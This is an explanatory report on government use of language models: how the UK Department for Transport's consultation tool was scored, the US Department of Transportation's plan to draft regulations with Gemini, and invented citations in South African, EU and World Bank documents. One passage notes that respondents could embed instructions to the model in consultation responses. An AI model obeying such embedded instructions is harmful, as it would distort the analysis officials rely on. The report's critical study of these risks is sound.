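To score the labels, the department calculates these measures for each answer and averages them. Suppose that 5,000 people comment on a plan to let drivers pay for parking only through an app. Of these, 4,950 complain only about the booking fee. The other 50 complain about the fee and add that some disabled drivers can't use the app. The tool labels the fee correctly every time but misses disabled access in all 50 answers:

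| Answers | Precision | Recall | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,950 about the fee | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 about the fee and disabled access | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Average of all 5,000 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

For disabled access alone, recall is zero. The other common measures don't reveal the problem either. If the list has 15 themes, the tool makes 75,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets all but 50 right, so its raw agreement with people is 99.9%. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that two analysts would reach by chance:

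κ = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa in this example is 0.99. The department published its scores by question, not by theme, so readers could not spot this kind of failure.

The tool gives a 95% confidence interval for each theme's share of the answers, but this wouldn't reveal answers where the tool had missed a theme. It calculates the interval by drawing 1,000 random samples from the answers it has labelled. If it has labelled no answer "disabled access", that theme's share is 0% in every sample, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

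The human review might catch the omission, but the department designed it to find common themes. In the department's example, with 5,000 answers and 15 themes, staff should start by reading 120 answers. This assumes that each theme appears in at least 5% of answers. A concern that appears in 1%, like disabled access here, has about a 30% chance of being missing from the sample. The golden insights may well include it, since the models process every answer, but staff would then rely on the tool to correct its own omission.

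### Accuracy in the blind test and in live use

In the blind test, people and the tool separately analysed the same set of about 9,100 answers. Only 600 came from a real consultation, on the Integrated National Transport Strategy, and the rest came from paid online volunteers. In live use, staff saw the tool's output and corrected it, and the evaluation compared the original output with the corrected version.

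| Task | Measure | Blind test | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding themes | Recall | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Finding themes | Precision | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Finding themes | F₁ | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Assigning themes to answers | Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Assigning themes to answers | Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Assigning themes to answers | F₁ | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Assigning themes to answers | Raw agreement | 93% | 98% |
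| Assigning themes to answers | Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Without human help, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes (75%) that people had found. On the worst of the 11 questions, it found 57%. These figures are approximate because another language model judged whether two themes matched, and it made mistakes. Half of the tool's themes matched nothing on the human lists. Some were probably real points that people had overlooked or thought minor, and others may have been hallucinations, but the evaluation did not separate them.

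The tool assigned too many theme labels. Its recall and precision suggest that it assigned roughly a quarter more than people did. Researchers who checked its work in live use complained that it sometimes "read too much between the lines", or misjudged whether a person was for or against something.

The labelling test was also easier because it used themes that people had written. The Department for Transport cites an earlier study by Francis and others in which language models worked from their own themes, and the best F₁ was only 0.45. If a theme is missing from the list, the tool can't assign it to any answer.

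The department concludes that the tool performs about as well as human experts, because it generally agreed with people as much as they agreed with each other. Kappa averaged 0.56 between the tool and people, and 0.52 between people. But trained crowd-workers, who often disagreed, labelled the answers to eight of the ten questions in this comparison. On another question, from live use, researchers corrected the tool's labels instead of starting afresh. Only the last question, from the transport strategy, allowed a blind comparison with two professional researchers, who worked for the department and had coded the answers separately. The tool did worse than they did, with a kappa of 0.60 against the human coding, compared with 0.77 between the two researchers. This sample was small, at 50 answers.

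### Did the reviewers agree, or just accept?

The live test covered 198,000 answers to 32 questions for finding themes, but only 720 answers for assigning themes to answers. The scores are high when reviewers change little of the tool's output. Reviewers may change little because the tool is right, or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. The department acknowledges that seeing the tool's answer first could have influenced the reviewers.

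The reviewers added no main themes on 12 questions about driving tests and ports. For ports, this is good evidence that the tool had not missed any, because each question had only about 34 answers and staff read them all. The driving-test questions had about 25,600 answers each, so staff read only a sample. The department attributes the better results on these questions to newer models and changes to its method. This is plausible, but the live test cannot distinguish an improvement in the tool from reviewers deferring to it.

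People may also influence each other in this way. When the department's two researchers coded answers separately, their raw agreement was 97% and their kappa 0.77. On two other questions, each reviewed labels the other had already assigned, and their agreement score was 0.99. The questions were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The British government has a similar tool called Consult, whose first live test was a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives an F₁ of 0.76 and a median review time of 23 seconds, which may be long enough to check a one-line answer but probably not a page of argument. According to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025), staff reviewed all 2,000 responses, and their disagreements with Consult had a "negligible" effect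 on the ranking of themes. However, missing a minority concern would change the ranking little, because a rare theme comes near the bottom whether the tool finds every mention of it or none.

### Differences between groups of respondents

The department tested whether its tool labelled some people's answers less accurately than others', using three questions put to about 1,200 paid volunteers. After adjusting for other characteristics, average F₁ differed between groups by at most about three percentage points. The tool was slightly more accurate for Asian respondents and those of mixed ethnicity than for white respondents. It scored slightly lower on answers from people whose main language was not English, but the difference was not statistically significant.

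The test included too few people to analyse from some groups that matter in transport. Only 11 of the volunteers were 70 or older, and only seven had no formal qualifications. All the volunteers used an online research platform, so they probably write more fluently than some people who answer consultations. The test also left out the theme-finding stage, where the tool could miss a group's main concern.

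### Where the department has used it, and what it saves

By the time of the evaluation, the department had used the tool on four projects:

- a consultation on the rules for booking driving tests, which supplied more than three quarters of the answers;
- a call for ideas for the Integrated National Transport Strategy;
- a call for evidence on net zero ports;
- a transport survey of residents of Kharkiv, with answers translated from Ukrainian.

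For a fifth consultation, *A railway fit for Britain's future*, officials had already found the themes by hand and used the tool's list only as a cross-check. In April, Horton (2026) reported in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* that the department had rolled out the tool, cutting processing times from months to hours.

The Department for Transport estimates that the tool saves 50–70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, one with about 15,000 responses. Using it for every consultation would save £1.5–4 million a year. The upper figure seems to treat all 55 consultations as medium-sized, costing £100,000 each (55 × £100,000 × 70% = £3.85 million). The call for evidence on ports was far smaller than a medium-sized consultation.

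The department also estimates that the tool has saved £500,000 and 15,000 hours. It compared the tool's cost with the cost of having people rigorously analyse every answer, but according to the evaluation, government teams sometimes analyse only a sample of a very large consultation. The real saving was therefore probably smaller, although the tool also covers the answers that a sample would leave out.

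Highways Magazine's *DfT eyes annual savings AI consultation analysis tool* points out that these are "opportunity cost" savings, meaning that staff have time for other work. It adds that in the department's earlier research, many members of the public expected such efficiencies to lead to job losses. Somebody could also try to change the tool's analysis by writing a consultation response that contains instructions to the language model. The department is still testing how well the tool resists this.

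### Why people can check a summary but not a forecast

In the parking example, an official who suspects that the tool missed disabled access can search the 5,000 answers for "disabled" or "wheelchair" and read the matches. Two people can also label the same random sample of answers and calculate how often the tool was wrong before anyone uses the results. Nobody can check a forecast of a new toll's effect this way, because the traffic it predicts does not exist yet. Even after the toll begins, analysts have to estimate what traffic would have been without it, as they did in New York.

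Checking a summary still involves judgement, since competent analysts can disagree about whether an answer mentions a theme. Even an accurate summary describes only the people who chose to respond. If 47% of answers mention a theme, that doesn't mean 47% of the public hold that view. In its internal guidance, the department therefore prefers phrases like "a dominant view was" to exact percentages.

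The tool can also correctly label an answer that contains a false claim. If a respondent cited a nonexistent study to argue that a new road would double the rate of childhood asthma, the tool would be right to assign the answer to a theme about health, and the evaluation would count the label as a success. Someone would still have to check whether the study exists.

### Submissions that cite invented sources

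This is a bigger problem for parliamentary inquiries, which invite submissions partly for the evidence they contain. In September 2026, the Guardian published an investigation of documents submitted to Australian parliamentarians. Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026) reports that the newspaper found at least 39 documents that misdescribed scientific research or cited nonexistent studies. A professor at the Australian National University warned that parliamentarians could base decisions on evidence that doesn't exist.

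The figure of 39 documents is a minimum count, not a rate, so a committee can't use it to estimate what share of its submissions to distrust. It also combines fabricated citations with misdescriptions of real studies. A fabricated citation is a strong sign that somebody used a chatbot without checking its output, but a misdescription is weaker evidence because people misdescribed studies long before chatbots existed.

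Australian committees had already met the problem in 2023, when a group of academics apologised to the Senate for a submission containing false allegations about large consulting firms. Information Age's *Australian academics caught in generative AI scandal* reports that one of them, James Guthrie, had used Google's Bard chatbot for research. iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'*, which appears to describe the same submission, reports that it was withdrawn only after Parliament had put it online. Senator Richard Colbeck asked whether committee secretariats have the capacity to check what they receive.

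A committee can also keep a disputed submission on the record, rather than have it withdrawn, and publish objections beside it. ANU's *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* describes a Senate inquiry into climate misinformation that received a submission citing nonexistent articles and wind farms. The Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1*, the list of submissions in the committee's report, includes one from Rainforest Reserves Australia together with responses from the American sociologist Robert Brulle, received in October 2025, and the Australian Conservation Foundation, received in March 2026. This approach is fair to the people concerned, but a reader who opens only the submission may never see the objections. It also depends on somebody outside the committee noticing the problem.

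A secretariat could automate part of the check by searching for every cited title in a database of publications. This would catch most fabricated citations, but it would also flag some real ones, such as obscure reports that the database doesn't cover. The secretariat could also make senders responsible. South Oxfordshire District Council, in England, asks anyone who uses AI to prepare a submission to declare it, check the facts and accept full responsibility for the content. A careless sender could easily ignore this, but a declaration would show officials which submissions to check first.

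Submissions can also expose errors in the government's own evidence. In 2025, Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, published a report on a A$3.48 million trial of age-checking technology, in support of the country's ban on social media for under-16s. According to Týden.cz's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026), a Czech account of another Guardian investigation, a submission to a Senate inquiry flagged at least two of the report's citations as apparent hallucinations. The Guardian then found errors in six citations in the same part of the report, including identification numbers that led to the wrong article or to none.

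The British organisation that ran the trial, the Age Check Certification Scheme, first denied using AI. It later said it had used ChatGPT to rewrite and shorten some paragraphs, but not to produce the content or the citations. The faulty citations were in a chapter on emerging technologies, while most of the report describes the organisation's own tests. Those citations can't have influenced the vote on the ban, because Parliament passed it in November 2024, before the report came out.

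## The US Department of Transportation's plan to draft rules with Gemini

In January 2026, the American investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, which also powers the British consultation tool. The department regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals, among much else. A federal regulation is a decision that companies have to obey, whereas a consultation summary or a parliamentary submission only informs a decision.

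### The demonstration and the meeting

In December 2025, Daniel Cohen told colleagues about a demonstration of AI's "potential to revolutionize the way we draft rulemakings". Cohen is the department's assistant general counsel for regulation, according to Global Government Forum's *US transport department 'to use AI to draft regulations'* (2026). More than 100 employees attended the demonstration, including senior lawyers and heads of division.

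The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into Gemini, which produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency describes a planned regulation and invites comments. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation. The presenter reportedly said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, and that most of the content of their preambles, the explanations published with the text, was "word salad".

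At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a goal of 30 days from the first idea to a complete draft ready for review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. He said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft out of Gemini, and that the department didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one, just one that was "good enough."

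The evidence for these statements varies. ProPublica read notes of the January meeting, and Cohen's message was in writing. But the presenter's claims come from the memories of staff who asked not to be named. Three people remembered that he showed little concern about hallucinations, while the 80% to 90% figure and the phrase "word salad" each come from one person. Some of the staff disliked the plan and may have remembered the presenter's most provocative lines best. Cohen, Zerzan and the department's spokesperson did not respond to ProPublica, so its report has no official explanation of what "good enough" meant or who would check the drafts.

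### What a rule must contain

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency generally has to publish a proposal, consider the public's comments and explain its final rule. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), in force since 27 May, lists what the department's own proposals and final rules must include. A language model can help with every part, but it can't complete any of the important ones alone:

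| Part of the rule | What a model can draft | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | a summary of the statute | a lawyer's judgement that the statute allows this rule |
| Text of the regulation | wording in the usual style | the choice of what to require, and of whom |
| Need and evidence | a summary of the studies that staff provide | new data, or assurance that nothing is missing |
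| Costs and benefits | an explanation of the method, and code for the sums | reliable figures for costs, accidents and injuries |
| Alternatives, if the rule is significant | a list of options with arguments for each | the department's actual reasons for rejecting them |
| Responses to comments, in the final rule | a sorted list of comments, and draft replies | officials' consideration of the comments, and any decision to change the rule |

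The procedures provide some protection against fabricated citations. The department must identify every important study it used and put the information it relied on in a public file, and it can't do this for a study that doesn't exist. A misattributed citation could still get through, because the cited study would be real and in the file.

Unsupported estimates could do more damage. Suppose the department values preventing a death at $13 million and proposes an extra yearly inspection for 100,000 freight wagons at $200 each, or $20 million a year. If the inspections prevent two deaths a year, the $26 million benefit exceeds the cost. If they prevent only one, the benefit is $13 million, and the department normally shouldn't issue the rule unless a statute or a compelling safety need requires it. Gemini could write an equally persuasive paragraph around either number of deaths. Only accident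 records or a study can show which is right, and under the procedures, the department is supposed to commission a study for many new rules if it has none.

### Is the preamble "word salad"?

Some passages in preambles hardly change from one rule to the next, such as those explaining how to submit a comment or which standard statutes apply. A model can write these passages, but a template can also produce them.

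A court reads the rest of the preamble to decide whether to uphold the rule. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026), a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact explains that a court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or if its explanation contradicts the evidence.

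The Supreme Court set out this test in 1983, in a case that one of the department's agencies lost. The agency had dropped a requirement for new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts without considering the obvious alternative of requiring airbags alone. That gap in its explanation was enough to lose the case. The case also shows that an agency needs good reasons to repeal a rule, not only to write one. This matters for the Gemini plan because the department's procedures call for removing at least ten existing regulatory burdens for each significant new regulation.

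The preamble to those procedures shows what such text is for. One commenter wanted the department to publish the complaints it uses to justify rules, and to stop relying on complaints it was still investigating. The department accepted the first suggestion and changed the regulation. It rejected the second, reasoning that the public could dispute the complaints once it had published them. A company deciding whether to sue would read this passage to see whether the department had answered the objection. Gemini could have written the passage, but somebody had to decide which suggestion to accept.

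Zerzan's "good enough" is also partly right, since courts require a rule to be reasonable and reasonably explained, not the best one possible. But the department's procedures set a higher standard for technical rules, which must use the "best and most relevant" information reasonably available. Ascher argues that if Zerzan meant inaccurate or inconsistent analysis was acceptable, he misunderstood how courts review an agency's work.

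### How much time would a faster draft save?

The plan could help the department write rules with fewer staff. A complex regulation can take months or years to write, and according to federal data cited by ProPublica, the department's workforce of 57,000 has shrunk by almost 4,000, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office. If Gemini quickly produced a first draft, the remaining experts could spend less time on routine text and more on the difficult parts. Several departmental offices would still review the result, as would the White House for significant rules.

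Supporters also see uses for AI before drafting. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* argues that AI is well suited to searching the huge body of existing regulations for duplication or rules that depart from their statutes. Staff can check each result against the text, so this is probably a safer use than drafting. The foundation accepts that a court could strike down a final rule because of an error, even a minor one that is easy to correct.

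Much of the time a rule takes is spent on steps other than writing the text, however. An agency within the department normally has to ask a task force for permission to start, and the task force's working group meets with each agency about once a month. Once a draft exists, other offices have seven days to comment and the drafting office has 14 days to respond. If both take all their time, only nine of Zerzan's 30 days are left for permission, research, economic analysis and the Secretary's approval. A faster draft doesn't shorten these steps by itself, though the department can waive or shorten some of them.

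The public then typically gets 60 days to comment on a significant rule. The department proposed its new procedures in May 2025, received 18 comments and published the final version more than eleven months after the proposal. Replying to 18 comments is very unlikely to have taken most of that time.

### Whether people can check the drafts

According to staff, the presenter said employees would catch hallucinations. One employee complained that their job would be to "proofread this machine product". Others warned that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules.

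In April, Ascher returned to the subject in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, an essay published by a Harvard law journal. In it, he is more positive about language models than the department's critics usually are. He thinks they can review literature, explain legal concepts, argue against a proposal and improve its prose, much as a junior lawyer would. But he argues that agencies shouldn't use a model's output when checking it would take as much work as doing the analysis themselves. For example, a lawyer can check whether a draft describes one court case correctly, but checking a claim that the rule is consistent with all relevant cases means doing the research again.

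An agency should therefore generate text only as fast as its staff can review it. If a draft runs to 100 pages and a careful reader needs three minutes a page, reading it once takes five hours, without checking any sources. That is 15 times as long as Zerzan allowed for producing it. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, proposed 12 minutes of human review for each AI-generated proposal to remove a regulation, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. The same reader would finish four pages in that time. Ascher therefore regards plans to automate most of the work with "extreme skepticism".

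His argument is strongest for the parts of a rule that depend on judgement. It is weaker for routine passages, which reviewers can compare with an earlier rule, and better models will probably make fewer mistakes in both. Part of his case doesn't depend on the error rate, though, because officials also discover by writing that their reasons are poor. According to a contribution to Notice & Comment, an official who has to write the first draft of a rule's defence may change their mind about the rule. Officials have less opportunity to reconsider when Gemini gives them a finished defence.

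The same contribution warns that an agency could instruct a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". The replies might look thorough even if nobody had considered whether the critics were right.

Summaries of comments are also difficult to check because an agency must respond to every significant issue, even if only one person raises it. If one engineer among 10,000 commenters points out that a required valve fails in cold weather, a summary that omits the comment could cause the agency to lose in court, even if the summary is otherwise accurate. A federal appeals court has said that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach an agency's duty to consider comments. Ascher suggests testing a model on the comments from past rules and comparing its summary with the agency's own analysis. This would be a good test if the agency counts the issues the model missed.

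### Does it matter who wrote the rule?

Lawyers disagree about whether using a model could in itself make a rule unlawful. One view, also published in Notice & Comment, is that a court will strike down a rule that leaves out key evidence or is inconsistently reasoned "regardless of whether AI was used". On this view, a sound rule should be equally likely to survive in court whoever drafted it. In his February article, Ascher raises the possibility that an official who merely approves Gemini's text could break the law even if the text is good, because the law requires the agency itself to consider the evidence and comments. He calls the arguments for this reasonable but untested.

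Other critics focus on the model. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American trade union federation, told a panel in July that courts may struggle to review a decision made by a "black box", according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). This is a serious problem if Gemini estimates how many accidents a rule will prevent, because the agency must be able to defend the estimate. It seems less serious if Gemini only writes up an argument that officials have worked out, because courts judge the published reasons and can't observe a human drafter's thinking either.

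Anyone bringing one of these challenges has to know that an agency used a model. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, writes in a paper abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026) that American agencies are already using AI to write regulations but don't acknowledge it in specific cases, and that readers may not be able to detect it. Courts also normally presume that officials have done their work properly, which makes it harder for a challenger to find out whether a model was used.

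### What has happened since January

Nobody appears to have publicly traced any of the department's published rules to Gemini, or any error or lawsuit to a rule drafted with it. ProPublica reported that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, but the rule was unpublished at the time, and the information came from one employee who had been briefed on it. Because agencies disclose so little, the absence of known cases is weak evidence that the department dropped the plan. Dooling and Ascher's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act* describes a final rule in which the Department of Veterans Affairs implied that it had used AI but declined to say how.

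Mistakes in a published document wouldn't settle the question either. For example, the preamble to the transportation department's new procedures places one provision in title 5 of the federal regulations instead of title 49. A person could easily have made that mistake.

In August, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued an AI policy that partly addresses the worry about checking. When staff use AI for a "final DOT action document", a qualified and responsible employee must review and validate the results. The policy sets no length or scope for that review, and it doesn't explicitly require the department to tell the public when a particular rule was drafted with AI. The department publishes a list of its AI uses, the *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), but the list's catalogue entry gives the period covered as October to mid-November 2025, before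 the Gemini demonstration.

The White House budget office has encouraged agencies to use more AI, most directly in an April 2025 memorandum. ProPublica found no explicit call for AI to write regulations in that memorandum or in the administration's other main AI documents. The department's August policy lists later budget office guidance on reporting AI use and on "unbiased AI principles", but nothing with a title about drafting rules.

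Under the August policy, the department will keep prompts and outputs for seven days and then automatically destroy them. Staff must first move anything that counts as an official record into a proper filing system. In *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn that agencies that fail to create records of their AI use shield their decisions from oversight. Ascher recommends that reviewers see the prompts behind a draft, because a leading question can produce a one-sided answer. Unless somebody has saved them, the prompts could be gone before the department's lawyers finish their review, and well before a 60-day comment period ends.

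## South Africa's withdrawn AI policy, and how often models invent references

Nobody appears to have publicly traced an error in an American regulation to Gemini, but South Africa's government has admitted to publishing a draft national policy on artificial intelligence that cited invented sources. Its communications department released the draft for public comment on 10 April 2026, and the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it on 26 April because the reference list included articles that did not exist.

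The 86-page draft proposed an AI Ethics Board, an AI Safety Institute and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI systems. It also called for guidelines on the government's use of AI and training for public servants in how to use it.

### Who could have checked the references

The draft developed from the department's *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2024), which had 12 references. All 12 reappear among the 67 in the 2026 draft. None of the five invented articles that journalists later named appears in the framework, so they must have entered the text between August 2024 and March 2026.

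The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) describes its own preparation as "consultative, and evidence-based". The department did desk research, consulted universities, companies and civil society, and received 32 submissions on the framework. Many people could have looked up a reference along the way:

| Stage | Date | Who could have checked |
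|---|---|---|
| Drafting | August 2024 to March 2026 | the drafters, their managers, the working group and outside experts |
| Approval | 25 March and 1 April 2026 | the minister's office, the committees of directors-general and ministers, and Cabinet |
| Signing | 9 April | the acting director-general and the minister |
| Public comment | from 10 April | anyone who read the draft |

The notice published with the draft dates the Cabinet approval to 25 March, "combined with" a special sitting on 1 April, which is why accounts mention both dates.

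Cabinet ministers can hardly be expected to look up journal articles, so they rely on the department that sends them the paper to check its sources. The minister's office did read the draft. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) quotes Malatsi as saying in September that his side had been "very, very robust in the feedback" from the first version onwards. But that feedback evidently didn't cover the sources, since he admitted, "We didn't interrogate the bibliography", according to *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026).

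A careful proofreader might have suspected the reference list without checking any sources. Entry 27 combines two separate works, one from Human Rights Watch and one from a technology news site. The list also misspells the name of Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, in the same way as the 2024 framework. Such slips are common, but these suggest that nobody had read the list closely in 19 months.

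### Found within two weeks of publication

Two outsiders noticed the problem at almost the same time. One was Tyronne McCrindle, who runs Article One, a South African group that promotes public participation in government. He had already asked the minister for more time to comment. McCrindle recounts in *AI Policy Debacle Shows Dangers of Technology Used Without Public Oversight* that somebody then told him the list cited a journal that didn't exist. He checked the list, found six sources that seemed fabricated, and wrote to the minister again on 24 April.

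The next day, News24 published *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026). The news site had gone through all 67 references, asked journal editors about some of them, and concluded that at least six were made up, though it could not establish the exact number. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, checked three by hand and reached the same conclusion.

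The department first called these "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the draft's substance. But it also said it needed time to find out where they came from, so it could not yet have known this. A day later, in a statement quoted in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), the minister said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility.

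The department may still have been right about the substance. *Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa's AI Policy Moment*, a blog post by a participant in the consultations, defends the draft as a strong policy produced by a rigorous process. Most of its proposals could have come from the framework and the submissions, without the invented articles. News24 did not report which passages, if any, relied on those articles. But readers need the references to check whether a proposal has evidence behind it, and after 25 April they could not trust any reference without looking it up.

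### Two invented references, taken apart

One entry credits V. Karr and L. Smith with a 2023 article on digital rights and AI governance in Africa, on pages 95 to 108 of the *Journal of African Law*, volume 67, issue 1. The journal, volume and issue exist, but the article is not in that issue, and News24 found no article with that title in any other journal.

A reader can discover this in a few minutes, starting with a search for the exact title in quotation marks. Finding no results suggests the article doesn't exist but doesn't prove it, because search engines miss some genuine articles, particularly from smaller journals. The reader can then check the table of contents for volume 67, issue 1 on the journal's website. If the article isn't there, the reference is wrong, and if no other journal has it either, the reference is almost certainly fabricated.

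Another entry, by O. Babatunde and P. Mnguni, is about regulating AI in South Africa and supposedly appeared in the *AI Policy Journal*. Even the journal seems to be invented, which makes this reference quicker to check, since a reader who looks for the journal's website or editors will find neither.

A mismatch between an article's subject and its journal is sometimes a sign that the reference is invented. The draft cites an article on legal frameworks for AI in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*. The journal's managing editor told News24 that it had published no such article and that nobody with the first author's surname had ever written for it.

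The list contains 17 journal articles, including the one in the nonexistent journal. Eight of them have no web link or DOI (a permanent number that leads to an article's page), and those eight include all five articles that News24 named as invented. The other three may well be genuine. An official who checked the entries without links first would probably have found an invented one almost immediately, though this shortcut fails when the model invents links too.

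### What officials admitted, and what they inferred

When Malatsi withdrew the draft, he confirmed that some sources were fictitious, but he was only inferring how they got there. "The most plausible explanation is that AI-generated citations were included without proper verification," he said, as quoted in The African Mirror's *SA Cabinet minister shamed, forced to withdraw AI drafted policy document* (2026). That article states as fact that AI had written the policy, which goes well beyond what he said.

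Better evidence came on 26 May, when the department's leaders appeared before a parliamentary committee. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that the director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said two officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document. They had not disclosed this during drafting. But the department has not established that ChatGPT produced the fake references.

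Jordan-Dyani suggested a different source for the fictitious references, a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. When the committee's chair asked whether the references had come from that document, she would not confirm it and said the investigation was continuing.

The Chilean explanation is hard to reconcile with the references. Of the five articles News24 named, four have "South Africa" in the title and the fifth has "Africa". A Chilean policy document would have little reason to cite them. Perhaps somebody asked a chatbot to adapt the Chilean text to South Africa and it adapted the bibliography as well. That would fit both accounts, but no official has said that this happened.

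### Suspensions, a panel and a redraft

Malatsi promised action against those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. TechCentral reported that the department had placed two officials on precautionary suspension, which is not a finding of guilt. In May the department expected disciplinary hearings to begin within weeks and the process to finish within 60 days. No outcome appears to be public.

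Members of Parliament asked whether two officials could account for the failure when so many people had handled the policy. Malatsi accepted that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". He and Jordan-Dyani also said that using AI was not itself misconduct, and that the problem was using it without disclosing it or checking the sources. Disclosure would have helped, because a reviewer who knows that a chatbot has edited a text has a reason to look up its references. If reviewers check references routinely, they don't have to rely on drafters to be honest about using AI.

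The minister appointed seven unpaid experts, chaired by Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand, to review the draft's positions, evidence and references. The department will still write the text. When asked whether the department had the expertise to lead policy in this field, Malatsi replied, "The truth of the matter is we don't."

The government announced Cabinet's approval of the withdrawal on 5 June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). ITWeb (2026) reported that an official notice dated 12 June made the withdrawal formal. By then the original comment period had ended.

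The timetable for the new draft has slipped as well. In May the department aimed to publish it for comment in January 2027 (Reuters, 2026, *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal*). By late October the plan was to take it to Cabinet by March 2027 and invite public comment only after that (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). On 24 November, Whitehead (2026) reported in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that officials had told the same parliamentary committee they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft. Because of references that one person could have checked in an afternoon, the public will probably get its second chance to comment about a year after the first.

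A week after its first investigation, News24 found faulty references in a second Cabinet-approved paper, this one from the Department of Home Affairs. Legalbrief's *Home Affairs to suspend officials over AI hallucinations* reports that several of these citations gave real titles with the wrong authors and dates. A quick search for the title would make these misattributed citations look genuine. Home Affairs hired two law firms to run the disciplinary process and to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

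### An EU agency and the World Bank

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published two reports with faulty sources in October and November 2025. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, grew suspicious when passages seemed inconclusive and links didn't open. According to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which cites the magazine Der Spiegel, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were incorrect.

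Some of the addresses looked generated, though a dead link alone doesn't prove that a source never existed, since websites move their pages. One address, supposedly for a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group, contained the name APT29, but Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard. A model predicting a likely address would use the common name, APT29. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, said one click would have been enough to find the problem.

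ENISA took responsibility, citing human error, and said that AI had been used for "minor editorial revisions". The South African officials and the company that tested age-checking technology in Australia gave similar accounts. Even editing can introduce false references, because a chatbot that edits a passage normally writes the whole passage out again, including any references and links, and it can change them or add new ones.

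The World Bank case involved a report on obesity in South Asia, published in March 2025. Muhammad Azam, a researcher in Lahore, saw it in a WhatsApp group for sports scientists and noticed problematic references. Retraction Watch's staff then found that 14 of the report's 148 references to academic articles were to papers that do not exist, according to the website's article *World Bank report 'removed for review' of nonexistent references*. They also looked up 32 of the 218 references to reports, policy documents and news articles, and could not find or verify at least 14 of them.

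The World Bank removed *Nourishing Tomorrow* (2025) for review and said it would republish the report with a note on any corrections. The authors did not explain the references, so the use of a language model is likely but not confirmed. The report's contents page lists a systematic review and meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies into overall estimates. An invented study in that chapter could have changed an estimate, but Retraction Watch did not report whether any of the 14 were used there.

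These figures also show how many references a reviewer would have to check. For South Africa, the table leaves out 28 entries that are submissions to the department and assumes that none of the six invented references was among them. The last column gives the chance that someone who checked ten references at random would have found at least one faulty one:

| Document | Faulty references | Share | Chance of finding one in ten checks |
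|---|---|---|---|
| South African draft, without submissions | at least 6 of 39 | 15% | 85% |
| World Bank report, academic articles | 14 of 148 | 9% | 64% |
| ENISA report | 26 of 492 | 5% | 42% |

Checking ten references at random would probably have stopped the South African draft, but would more likely than not have missed the problem in the ENISA report. Checking 50 would have raised the chance of finding it to about 94%. These shares can't be applied to government documents in general, because people examined these three documents after noticing something wrong.

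### How often do references turn out to be false?

Researchers have measured false references in two ways, by searching published papers for them and by asking models to produce some.

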